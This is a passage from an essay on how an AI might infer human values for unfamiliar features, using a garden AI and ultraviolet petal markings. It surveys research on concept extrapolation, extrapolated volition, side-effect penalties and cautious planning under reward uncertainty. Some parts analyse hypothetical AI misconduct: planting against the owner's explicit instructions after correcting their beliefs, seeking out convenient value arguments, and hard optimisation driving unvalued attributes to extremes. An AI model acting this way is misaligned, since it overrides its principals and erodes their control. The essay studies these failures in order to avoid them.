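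A stranger's fate is a better test of whether people can intrinsically value things they will never perceive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. He wants her to be cured, and she is, but they never meet again and he never finds out. Because his desire was about her health, her recovery fulfils it whether or not he hears of it. Parfit doubts that this makes his own life go better. But this doesn't mean he only wanted the pleasure of hearing good news, since a false report would presumably not have satisfied him.

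The stranger is a counterexample to the view that people care only about what they will perceive, but not to Q Home's view, because anyone can understand what it means for a sick person to recover. Q Home's test depends on how complicated a thing is, and some invisible things are simpler than visible ones. Ultraviolet markings may also pass, because they are simple, still shapes that are easy to follow in a false-colour photograph. Their resemblance to markings people already like strengthens the case. The test would more plausibly exclude the regularity in ten thousand leaf angles, although people can see every leaf.

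Critics object that people value some things partly because they cannot fully comprehend them. Many people, for example, would find a completely predictable friend dull. Critics also point out that people choose food or paintings using mental processes they don't understand. Q Home answers that understanding how something normally behaves is enough. A caveman understands his spear without knowing about atoms, and the brain processes that lead a person to judge a painting beautiful can count as part of that person's ability to comprehend.

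This answer makes the principle harder to refute but also less useful. If everything the brain responds to counts as comprehended, the leaf angles might count too, provided they slightly affect which bed visitors choose. So might the edge directions that adults' ratings of buildings tracked. An AI would then have to find out whether people respond to faint statistical structure before it could use the principle to exclude it.

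The argument is also mainly about the values people have now. Q Home expects values to grow from simpler things to more complicated ones, so the principle doesn't imply that an owner who learned about ultraviolet markings would stay indifferent to them. It suggests that any new liking would develop from an old one, but not which one. An owner who likes bold patterns might come to like the markings as one, or might see them as a signal for insects and not care about them.

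### Beauty by and for machines

People may also form preferences about unfamiliar things while working with a machine. Arielli compares people who use image generators with clients who hire an architect. He calls it naive to think clients already know exactly what they want, because the architect's suggestions also influence their choices. He makes a similar point about a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's description, since the drawing can change what the witness remembers.

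If the garden's owner developed a taste for ultraviolet in this way, for example from the AI's false-colour pictures, there might be no earlier preference for the AI to discover. The AI could later predict the owner's choices accurately, but only because its pictures had influenced them.

The title of Arielli's chapter raises the question of whether art must be made by and for humans. An AI could, for example, plant a garden for neither humans nor bees, perhaps choosing ultraviolet patterns that another machine with a camera would score highly. On a response-dependent account, the garden could be beautiful to machines if they counted as suitable observers. But a high score isn't obviously a form of pleasure, and even less obviously the desire to desire that Lewis requires for valuing. Unless machines can value things in one of these ways, the score would show only that the garden matched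 what the scoring system was trained to favour.

Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that the problem of aligning AI with human values, as usually described, includes aesthetic values as well as moral ones. She uses examples from computer vision to suggest that AI may be misaligned with human values in art. But she also argues that we don't want AI to be fully aligned with people's aesthetic values, which supports what she calls Peterson's moderate value alignment thesis.

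One reason to agree with her is that artists have often made work that people learned to like only later. An AI that offered people only what they already liked could never do this. The garden AI might add ultraviolet patterns as an experiment, without claiming to know that the owner would prefer them. The experiment would be harmless if the marked flowers looked the same to the owner as unmarked ones and cost the same. If they replaced roses the owner loves, the AI would need a better reason for planting them.

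## Proposals that infer what people would value

The garden AI has to plant something, even if its owner has no settled preference about ultraviolet markings. Researchers have proposed several ways for an AI to infer what people would value from what it already knows about them. The simplest is to use the trained preference model's score for the marked bed, but outside the training range that score depends on things unrelated to human values, such as the camera's units and the network's starting weights.

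### Deriving value from effects

De Font-Reaulx suggests that an AI should infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help. An AI that knew about this desire and belief could predict her choice even if it had never seen her make a medical decision.

He calculates the value of an outcome o as

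V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and the x's are other outcomes that o affects. The impact of o on x is the expected value with o minus the expected value without it:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

P(x | o) is the probability of x if o happens.

Suppose the owner grows courgettes beside the flower bed and values a good crop at 10 and a poor one at 0. Ultraviolet markings attract more bees, and bees pollinate courgettes. The following probabilities are made up. Many bees come with probability 0.7 if the petals have markings and 0.4 if they don't. A good crop has probability 0.8 with many bees and 0.4 with few. The chance of a good crop is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 with markings and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56 without, so the impact on the crop is

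(10 × 0.68 + 0 × 0.32) − (10 × 0.56 + 0 × 0.44) = 1.2

The extra bees might also sting someone. If the markings raise the chance of a sting from 5% to 10%, and the owner values a sting at −4 and no sting at 0, the impact of the added risk is −0.2. The markings are then worth r + 1.0, where r is their intrinsic value. This owner wants bees only for the courgettes, so a separate term for the bees' visits would count the crop twice.

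The result depends on what else is in the garden. De Font-Reaulx points out that a vaccine is worth little to someone who is already immune. Similarly, if a neighbour's hives already supplied plenty of bees, the markings would hardly affect the crop.

The AI must also separate the effect of the markings from the effects of whatever tends to accompany them. If marked flowers usually hold more nectar, the bees may be coming for the nectar. De Font-Reaulx therefore replaces the ordinary conditional probabilities with causal ones, which describe what would happen if someone added the markings without changing anything that normally leads to them.

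None of this helps the AI find r, which is an input to the formula. The AI should plant the markings if r is 0, which makes them worth 1.0, but not if r is −3, which makes them worth −2.

A guess of 0 is reasonable for an owner who will never see ultraviolet. A defender of the method could say that most unperceived features are like this, and carbon monoxide certainly seems to be. But the guess assumes that people value for its own sake only what they can sense, and Parfit's wish for a stranger's recovery is a counterexample. The AI also can't fill in r just by predicting pleasure. De Font-Reaulx says that evidence has made it implausible that people's most basic evaluations are just pleasure and pain.

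### Values that rest on false beliefs

The formula uses the person's probabilities, not the AI's. That works for Miriam, who knows what vaccines do. But an owner who has never heard of ultraviolet markings doesn't expect them to affect the courgettes, so their impact given the owner's beliefs is 0, not 1.0. Taken literally, the formula also fails in the case it should handle best, because a visitor who has never heard of carbon monoxide would assign no value to keeping it out of the glasshouse.

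The obvious fix is to combine the person's basic values with the AI's more accurate beliefs. Few people would object to this in the case of carbon monoxide, or in the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one with petrol he mistakes for gin. De Font-Reaulx raises a harder case, a person who smokes only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health. He leaves open whether an AI should help this person to smoke.

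The garden's owner might wrongly believe that plants with marked petals give visitors sunburn, and ask the AI not to plant any. An AI that corrected this belief in its calculations would conclude that the owner's values favour the marked plants, and would plant them anyway. But the owner might mind being overruled far more than a poor crop.

The formula can take this into account if being overruled is one of the outcomes. Suppose the owner values it at −5, and planting the markings against instructions raises its probability from 0 to 0.9. The impact is −4.5, which outweighs the gain of 1.0, so the AI would do better to explain about sunburn first. But the AI will only reach this answer if it has noticed that the owner cares about being overruled, which is hard to learn from ratings of flower beds.

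### Carrying an old goal into a new model of the world

Other researchers start from the concepts people use to express their preferences. If an AI's goal is defined in one model of the world, it might no longer have a clear meaning once the AI adopts a better model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that aims to keep a space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it needs a new way to tell whether it has succeeded.

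De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old goal. If φ is the translation and U the old utility function, the new utility of a state s is U(φ(s)). Where no single old state matches, φ gives a probability for each old state, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc chooses the translation φ that makes the two models as interchangeable as possible. Someone should be able to translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back with little loss. The same should work in the opposite direction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. He measures the loss with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

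He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found several possible translations. The best one matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one and treated the new middle position as about equally likely to be the old second or third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If the agent had valued the second position at 0.2 and the third at 0.6, the new middle position would be worth about 0.4.

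In the garden example, suppose the old model contains bare soil, worth 0, and a yellow bed, worth 1. The new model contains bare soil, a yellow bed with ultraviolet markings and a yellow bed without them. Karni and Vierø's theory has no rule for an outcome that splits in two like this, but de Blanc's method does. If the two yellow beds behave alike in every way the old model tracks, both translate to "yellow bed" and are worth 1.

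The problem is that translating the old goal necessarily leaves the AI indifferent to ultraviolet itself, because the old goal includes no preference about it. The AI might still favour the marked bed if that bed differed in some way the old model already covered, such as producing more seed, but that would be another instrumental value.

De Blanc also assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, and he lists replaced sensors as a problem for others to solve. Adding an ultraviolet camera, or a new receptor to an eye, would break this assumption. Leaving the new readings out of the comparison would make the method work again, but only by ignoring the newly detected feature. He describes the method as ad hoc and intends it as a starting point. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, since they somehow manage to do so.

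### Concepts with more than one heir

Stuart Armstrong, who together with Mindermann argued that behaviour does not determine preferences, has worked on this problem for years. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes how the concepts behind a goal can break down when a model of the world changes. He calls this breakdown "model splintering" and calls extending the concept to the new model "concept extrapolation".

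Sometimes a concept has only one plausible successor. The concept of energy that physicists used after Einstein, for example, clearly continued the old one. But the everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. The owner's liking for bold markings might split similarly, into a liking for strong patterns in whatever light the petals reflect and a liking for strong patterns the owner can see.

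Armstrong wants the AI to list the possible meanings of its goal before choosing between them. His team made a test with photographs in which every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it and every other face had "sad". An AI trained on these could be relying on either the faces or the words. When it encounters a smiling face labelled "sad", it should recognise that its goal could mean two things. Armstrong thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting the right meaning onto the list.

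The new pictures don't need labels for this to work. Armstrong gives the example of pictures that show either two zeros or two ones, stacked vertically. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any curve of any digit could also tell the pictures apart. If the AI encounters pictures with a zero above a one, it learns that the upper and lower digits can differ. In the garden example, photographs of plain yellow petals with strong ultraviolet markings could show the AI that visible and ultraviolet markings don't always go together, even if nobody rated the photographs. But they would not show which kind of marking the owner cares about.

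If the AI can't decide between the candidates, Armstrong suggests a cautious compromise, such as adding the logarithms of their scores. In the made-up example below, one candidate counts only visible boldness, and the other counts the sum of visible and ultraviolet boldness.

| Bed | Visible boldness | Ultraviolet boldness | Visible only | Both | Sum of scores | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
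| Roses | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2.77 |
| Mixed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2.89 |
| Plain petals | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 2.30 |

Adding the scores favours the plain petals, which would look dull to the owner if only visible markings count. Adding their logarithms instead penalises a very low score on either candidate, so the mixed bed comes first. Armstrong calls this kind of compromise a placeholder and acknowledges that it doesn't work when the candidates are opposites. They may be opposites here. If the owner might find ultraviolet markings either beautiful or garish, no amount of them would be a compromise.

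### When a new feature should make no difference

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong on AXRP, objected that the world gains new features all the time and most of them are irrelevant. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new length almost every day. Past behaviour can't rule out that someone who has always wanted more money in the bank will want less once the blockchain reaches a certain length, so an AI would need some other way to dismiss this possibility.

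Armstrong replied that such a reversal would be strange, since no other human preference works that way, and people would say they didn't want theirs to. An AI could take these second-order preferences into account. He also expected strange possibilities to cancel out. A person who has always valued something at 1 might suddenly value it at 0 or 2, and if these are equally likely, the average is still 1. Filan asked how the AI would know they are equally likely without a programmer telling it. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction in science, where we also have to assume that some patterns are more likely to continue than others.

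This default seems good enough for the blockchain, since anyone who understands what a blockchain is can confirm that its length doesn't affect how much money they want. For ultraviolet, the default would preserve the yellow flower bed's old value whether or not the petals have markings, as de Blanc's method also would.

But Filan pointed out that some new features are very important, such as one that switched off everyone's consciousness. Armstrong relies on human judgment to tell important features from irrelevant ones, and that judgment is less reliable for ultraviolet. The owner can understand what ultraviolet markings are and still not know whether they would matter once seen.

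It is also hard to say what counts as a successful extrapolation. Armstrong's favourite example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Most people now consider this an improvement, but we judge it by the values it produced. An owner who gained ultraviolet vision and loved the petals would probably call the AI's extrapolation a success, and so would an owner led to love something else.

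### From noticing a misfit to reaching a verdict

In 2026 Armstrong proposed a research programme on what he now calls value generalisation. He distinguishes three kinds:

- Naive generalisation extends the concepts a system learned in training, whatever they happen to be. The preference model's score for the marked bed is an example.
- Guided generalisation relies on people to keep correcting the system.
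- Explicit generalisation means that the system can itself extend concepts sensibly to new cases, roughly as people do. Human oversight still helps, but the system doesn't depend on it.

Armstrong thinks only the explicit kind will be reliable enough for powerful AI. He bases his plan on how people seem to handle unfamiliar situations. They notice that a situation doesn't fit their usual concepts, then work out which concepts do apply or whether they need a new one. They weigh these concepts against each other to reach a verdict, and if a new concept proves useful, they keep it.

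It is hard for the AI to recognise when something is new in a way that might affect what people value, because nearly every situation is new in some way. An AI taking photographs, for example, never sees exactly the same arrangement of clouds twice. An ultraviolet pattern on a petal may be easier to recognise as relevant, because it at least resembles things people already care about.

The AI's conclusion may depend largely on which of three accurate descriptions of the markings it uses. If it classes them as decoration, the owner's love of bold patterns seems relevant. If it classes them as signals to insects, the number of bees they attract is what matters. If it treats them as a chemical property of the petal, like acidity, it will probably ignore them unless they are harmful.

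Armstrong illustrates the danger with an old story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. He gave one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models a version in which someone takes "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this small, pale and rather stupid fellow is not human. The model's answer mentioned the similarity to the story but treated the fellow as human, and never raised the possibility that it was a chicken. This is weak evidence about what models can do. Armstrong used a single prompt, worded to mislead, and many people might have given the same answer. The model also had only a written description, while someone watching Diogenes would have seen the chicken.

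More broadly, Armstrong claims that language models lack "strong generalisation", the mix of abilities that lets people plan in new situations without losing track of what is going on. He believes that models mostly recombine their training data and cannot infer very far beyond it. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 count against this. In October, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the work, and OpenAI published the proof with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Even if the models only recombined known ideas, many proofs by human mathematicians do the same.

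It is easier to defend Armstrong's narrower claim that values can't be tested the way mathematics and science can. A proof checker can catch a model's mathematical mistakes, and an experiment can show that a scientific theory is wrong. Armstrong also points out that scientists can discard a concept that stops being useful, as biologists discarded vital force, but an AI told to prevent suffering must not discard the concept of suffering. Similarly, the garden AI might predict light well using only wavelengths, but it would still need a concept of colour to understand what its owner likes.

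Armstrong's programme doesn't depend on the claim about language models, but he thinks the work on values becomes more urgent if these models are beginning to generalise well. He also warns that this work would probably make AIs more capable in other ways, since an AI that extends human values to new situations has to learn a great deal about how those situations work.

### Asking what people would want with wider senses

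An AI could try to predict its owner's idealised preferences, meaning what the owner would prefer with fuller knowledge, more reflection or wider experience, instead of extending the owner's present concepts. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these idealised wishes agreed.

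For carbon monoxide, the AI only needs to imagine visitors who know more. But if Lewis is right that people ordinarily learn what a new experience is like by having it, they couldn't judge from knowledge alone whether ultraviolet petals are beautiful. The AI would have to ask what people would want if they could also perceive more.

It would then have to decide which senses to add. The lens of the eye normally blocks most ultraviolet light, and people who have had a lens removed can see some of it, usually as a whitish blue or violet. An extra type of receptor might instead produce a completely new colour. A honeybee's receptors would let the owner see ultraviolet but hardly any red. There is also no obvious reason to stop at light, since bumblebees can detect weak electric fields around flowers. The owner's favourite flower bed could be different in each case.

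Yudkowsky proposes settling such choices by having the AI extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. People could then choose which senses to imagine having. But gaining one new sense might change which others a person would choose, much as learning to enjoy music might make someone more interested in dance, so the AI would need to know whether to ask before or after the person gains that sense.

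The order in which an owner gains new senses can affect what they value, even if they end up with the same senses. In Aleem and colleagues' model of taste, people learn only when a reward differs from what they expected. Suppose that some flowers have both an ultraviolet pattern and a scent that ordinary people can't smell, and that these flowers always bring a reward of 1. An owner who gains ultraviolet vision first will learn to expect the full reward from the pattern, so its weight rises to 1. When the owner later becomes able to smell the scent, the reward is no longer a surprise, so the weight on the scent stays at 0.

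| Order of new senses | Weight on pattern | Weight on scent | Value of a silk petal with the pattern but no scent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smell first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table assumes that all weights start at 0 and that the pattern and scent are equally strong. More experience of real flowers would not make these owners agree more, because each of them already predicts the reward perfectly. They would agree only after encountering the pattern and the scent separately. Real animals show a similar effect, called blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin found in rats in the 1960s.

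A defender of coherent extrapolated volition could point out that it already allows for such disagreement. All three owners value the real flower at 1, so the AI could plant it and take no position on the silk petal. Versions of the owner with very different senses would presumably still agree about carbon monoxide. The proposal is therefore more useful for identifying which questions have a stable answer than for settling whether ultraviolet petals are beautiful.

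An owner with many new senses might also be a different person, like Conitzer's ants that understand spaceships. The AI could reduce this problem by changing the imagined owner less, but that owner could then tell the AI less about ultraviolet.

### Anchoring values in evolution

Roger Dearnaley considers coherent extrapolated volition too loosely defined to guide research, since nobody knows whether the process settles on a single answer. He proposes defining human values through evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour by how it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. He defines them as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have and mostly share. These include preferences for fairness, honesty, flowers, parks and temperatures of around 24°C.

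An AI could then study values as it studies other facts about a species, and could explain some of those values. For example, Dearnaley suggests that people like flowers because flowers tended to grow in good places to gather food. Even if an AI extended this liking to ultraviolet patterns that indicate food, people who can't see the patterns would get none of the pleasure from them that they get from flowers.

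Dearnaley describes evolved values as a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. Human extinction ranks far below survival, but outcomes for the moons of Jupiter are mostly unranked. Our ancestors never saw ultraviolet patterns, so two flower beds that differ only in ultraviolet are probably unranked too.

People can leave two beds unranked without valuing them equally. An AI that maximises a utility function has to give each bed a number, and Dearnaley accepts any function that respects the ranking people do have. That would include both a function that adds 5 for ultraviolet markings and one that subtracts 5. The choice between them would depend on something other than human values, as with the weight z when ultraviolet never varied in the photographs.

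Some evolved preferences also suit the past better than the present. People love sugar and fat, which were once scarce, and many now become ill from eating too much of them. Dearnaley expects AIs to ask which preference they should respect in such cases. He answers that people also evolved the ability to reflect on their impulses and override them, so the AI should ask what people would want if they knew more and reflected more, perhaps only up to a point. Critics reply that this makes his proposal more an extension of coherent extrapolated volition than an alternative to it. Dearnaley largely accepts this, but thinks evolutionary psychology provides a firmer starting point.

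Critics also point out that humans evolved a taste for dominance and a tendency to favour their own group, which nobody wants a powerful AI to copy. Dearnaley replies that the AI is meant to serve people's values, not to have human drives itself. This answers part of the objection, but the AI would still be serving people who have those drives. He also concedes that evolutionary psychology is immature, since its explanations are easier to invent than to test.

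### When evolution casts doubt on values

The facts that Dearnaley would use to identify human values can also be a reason to distrust those values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this with an imaginary pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learned that you had taken the pill, you would no longer have good grounds for the belief, though it might still be true. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like this pill, because it gave people values that helped them reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

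Global debunking arguments challenge all moral values, while local ones challenge particular values, such as the desire for revenge or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Dale and Saad don't assume that any of these arguments succeed, but they argue that the arguments matter to AI because an AI might come across them and change its behaviour, and because people's idealised preferences might reflect them. If people with full information would give up a value after learning where it came from, an AI that follows their idealised preferences should give it up too.

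Debunking arguments threaten a liking for flowers less than they threaten a moral belief. Dale and Saad note that such arguments don't work against rules of etiquette, because our attitudes determine those rules and there is no independent truth for us to have missed. Taste in flowers looks similar, so the owner who learns that people like flowers because flowers once led to food has not discovered a mistake. The owner might still lose interest in some flowers after thinking about it, and idealised preferences would reflect that change.

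Debunking could affect the garden more by changing how much weight the bees' experience gets. Many people give an insect's experience little or no weight. If reflection on evolution undermined that attitude, the AI might have to consider how the bees experience the petals. Flowers with ultraviolet markings, which bees can see, could then be worth planting even if the markings didn't benefit the owner or the courgettes. But this would be a large change in values to base on a disputed argument.

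Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much, because the wrong response could make a safe AI dangerous, while the right one would not make a dangerous AI safe. They also worry that an AI might seek out arguments for values it would find easier to satisfy. If ultraviolet patterns were easy to produce and roses were hard to grow, the garden AI would have a motive to believe that its owner secretly preferred ultraviolet.

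Their own proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that misleads one member would hopefully not mislead the rest. In the garden, one member might judge changes by their effects, another by the owner's existing concepts and a third by idealised preferences. They would probably all vote to repair the leaking heater but disagree about replacing the roses with marked petals, so the roses would stay.

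Dale and Saad acknowledge that this is less suitable where doing nothing is also dangerous, as on a motorway. A slow vote about carbon monoxide could also be fatal. Agreement would be weak evidence if the members shared a blind spot, so Dale and Saad recommend varying their design and training data. But if every member had learned the owner's taste from the same photographs, none would have independent evidence about ultraviolet.

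## Proposals that hold back or ask people

The garden AI may have to choose between flower beds before anyone has worked out what its owner would think of the flowers' ultraviolet markings. It could ignore ultraviolet, avoid beds where ultraviolet might matter a great deal, or turn the markings into something the owner can sense and ask for an opinion. Each option lets the AI act without first predicting what the owner would value, but each depends on its own assumptions.

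### Giving the feature no weight

The simplest policy is to set the weight on ultraviolet to 0 and plan using only the other features. This leaves the AI free to change ultraviolet by any amount. Suppose the owner wants the garden to look brighter at night. Some petals and pollen glow in visible colours under an ultraviolet lamp, and a stronger lamp makes them glow more. An AI with no weight on ultraviolet would keep adding lamps as long as the glow improved its score, even at levels that burn visitors' eyes.

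*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI whose goal includes only some of the attributes of the world that people value. Resources are limited, so the AI eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. The paper proves that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its goal.

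For example, suppose a garden's value is its visible beauty plus its insect life, and the squares of the two can add up to at most 100. A garden with 7 of each is worth 14. An AI that counts only beauty will raise it to 10, which leaves nothing for insects. The AI's score rises from 7 to 10, while the garden's value falls from 14 to 10.

The proof assumes that people always want more of each attribute, which may not be true of ultraviolet. If the owner is indifferent to ultraviolet and the lamps have no side effects, an extreme level does no harm. Giving ultraviolet a weight of 0 in effect assumes that both conditions hold.

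Replacing the 0 with a rough guess may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) shows that a goal can be right about almost every outcome and still lead to disaster if an AI optimises it hard enough. In the paper's example, an AI controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the setting valued at 0 makes two trains crash. An AI that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0 will choose the crash. The example doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a goal.

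Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the options with the best scores. Suppose a garden AI has 1,000 planting plans and mistakenly gives the highest score to a dangerous one. An ordinary optimiser would choose that plan. A quantilizer that picks from the top 100 would choose it 1% of the time, but would usually plant a slightly less attractive garden.

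### Keeping the feature near its usual level

The AI could also keep ultraviolet near its current level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an AI holds the unmentioned attributes constant and correctly values the others at those levels, any gain in its score is a real gain for people. The garden AI could then brighten the beds with ordinary lamps but not ultraviolet ones.

One reason to favour the usual level is that people may have helped set it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that side effects tend to be harmful because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, people have probably been taking care not to break it.

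This reasoning is only partly convincing for ultraviolet. Growers bred flowers for how they look and smell to people, so the ultraviolet patterns in a garden are weak evidence of human taste. But people's eyes and skin, and the local bees, have coped with roughly the usual level of ultraviolet, so staying near it probably avoids the worst harms. The usual level is therefore better evidence about instrumental value than about whether the owner would find the markings beautiful.

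Shah and colleagues' experiments show a similar gap. Their algorithm infers a person's preferences from the state in which they left a simulated room. When an intact vase stood in the person's way, the algorithm inferred that the person wanted it intact, and the robot went around it. When the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, the algorithm learned almost nothing from its being intact, and the robot broke it. A cruder rule that penalised every change to the room saved both vases. Ultraviolet is like the second vase, because gardeners have never had a reason to avoid disturbing it.

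The cruder rule did worse in a room with a toy train, where the robot immediately broke the train because a broken train stays in the same place. Similarly, a garden AI that tried to keep ultraviolet light at its 9 a.m. level might shade the flowers at noon.

To avoid this, developers can compare the garden with how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. The sun would have climbed anyway, so the AI would leave the flowers unshaded. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this kind of baseline as common in research on side effects. But it can stop the AI from making changes people want. In another of Shah and colleagues' tests, the train needed a new battery to keep running. The robot with an inaction baseline treated inserting the battery as a side effect and let the train stop, unless its instructions explicitly rewarded a running train.

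Developers also have to decide how to measure change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that these penalties may be very sensitive to how the AI represents the world, so the camera's units could again affect the result. The usual level is also hard to maintain for features nobody has listed, such as regularities in leaf angles, because any new planting will change some of them.

### Planning for the worst

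An AI can consider every weight consistent with people's judgments instead of settling on one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposed this for robots whose designers write a reward function by hand. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for these kinds of terrain and never thinks of lava. If the robot later encounters lava, the reward function still assigns it an arbitrary value, which could lead the robot straight into it.

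Their solution is to treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, and to interpret it in light of the terrain she had in mind. If her true reward is w* and she writes w̃, they assume

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(βV)

Here V is how well a robot following w̃ would do on Alice's training map, judged by w*, and β is how good she is at writing rewards. The map has no lava, so V is the same whether w* gives lava a weight of −10 or +10. The reward she wrote therefore doesn't help the robot tell which weight is right. The robot samples the rewards that remain plausible and takes the route that does best in the worst case.

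In simulations with lava on about 5% of the test map, robots that planned this way drove into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings for lava. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. Similarly, if visible and ultraviolet markings had always matched in the photographs, a cautious garden AI would favour beds that are bold in both.

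The method worked less well when software first classified the terrain as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to learn from behaviour planned using those labels instead of the raw sensor readings, which made it harder to work out which rewards fitted the behaviour and how uncertain to be about them. A garden AI could have similar trouble with an unfamiliar ultraviolet pattern if its score depended on the names of familiar flowers instead of the camera's readings.

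Suppose garden A scores 0.8 and has no ultraviolet markings. Garden B scores 1.0 on its visible features and has three units of ultraviolet. The weight on ultraviolet could be −0.2, 0 or +0.2, all equally likely.

| Weight on ultraviolet | Value of garden A | Value of garden B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| +0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Average | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Worst case | 0.8 | 0.4 |

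An AI that maximises the average picks B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would do the same if it were certain the weight was 0, so its uncertainty makes no difference. An AI that maximises the worst case picks A.

But the cautious choice depends on which level of ultraviolet counts as zero. Suppose three units is normal for a garden, and the developers set that level as zero. Garden A now has −3 units and is worth 1.4, 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the weight, while B has 0 units and is always worth 1.0. The cautious planner now picks B, although neither garden has changed and the difference in value between them is the same as before for each weight.

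Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a cautious planner needs a reference point, such as the starting state or the average of what the robot encountered in training. The training average worked best in their tests, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously. Developers of a worst-case planner therefore still have to decide what the usual level is.

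An AI could avoid this problem by minimising regret, the most it could lose by choosing one garden over the other. It could lose up to 0.8 by choosing A and up to 0.4 by choosing B, so it picks B wherever the developers put the zero. But regret depends on which gardens are available, so adding a third could change the choice between the first two.

### Preference models with uncertainty estimates

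Most preference models give only a score, so developers need a way to estimate its uncertainty. They often train an ensemble, a group of models with different random starts, and measure how much the members disagree.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules for turning an uncertain score into a cautious one are limits or approximations of a single formula. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a system on a preference model's score.) If E is the average over the possible scores r, the cautious score is

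−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

A smaller β makes the AI more cautious. Garden B's score is 0.99 when β is 10, 0.88 when β is 1, and 0.51 when β is 0.1. It approaches the worst case of 0.4 as β approaches 0. Garden A's score is always 0.8, so the AI switches from B to A when β falls below about 0.55.

A common shortcut is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average score. Hahami and colleagues show that this is exact if the possible scores follow a bell curve but can be far too pessimistic otherwise. With β at 0.1, the shortcut gives garden B a score of −0.2, lower than any of its three possible values.

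All these rules need good estimates of the uncertainty. One way to get them, which *RewardUQ* (2026) compares with several others, is to work out how well the training pairs determine each weight. In a simplified version for the garden, u units of ultraviolet add an uncertainty of

u / √(λ + S)

Here S is the sum of the squared differences in ultraviolet within the training pairs, and λ is a constant the developers choose. If λ is 1 and ultraviolet never differed within a pair, three units of ultraviolet add an uncertainty of 3. If it differed by one unit in each of 10,000 pairs, they add only 0.03.

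This would alert developers to ultraviolet that never varied in the photographs, but it would fail for carbon monoxide that varied independently of how the glasshouses looked. Raters who don't know about the gas choose the same way as raters who don't care about it, so the model would assign almost all its probability to a weight of 0, and even a cautious planner would take no precautions.

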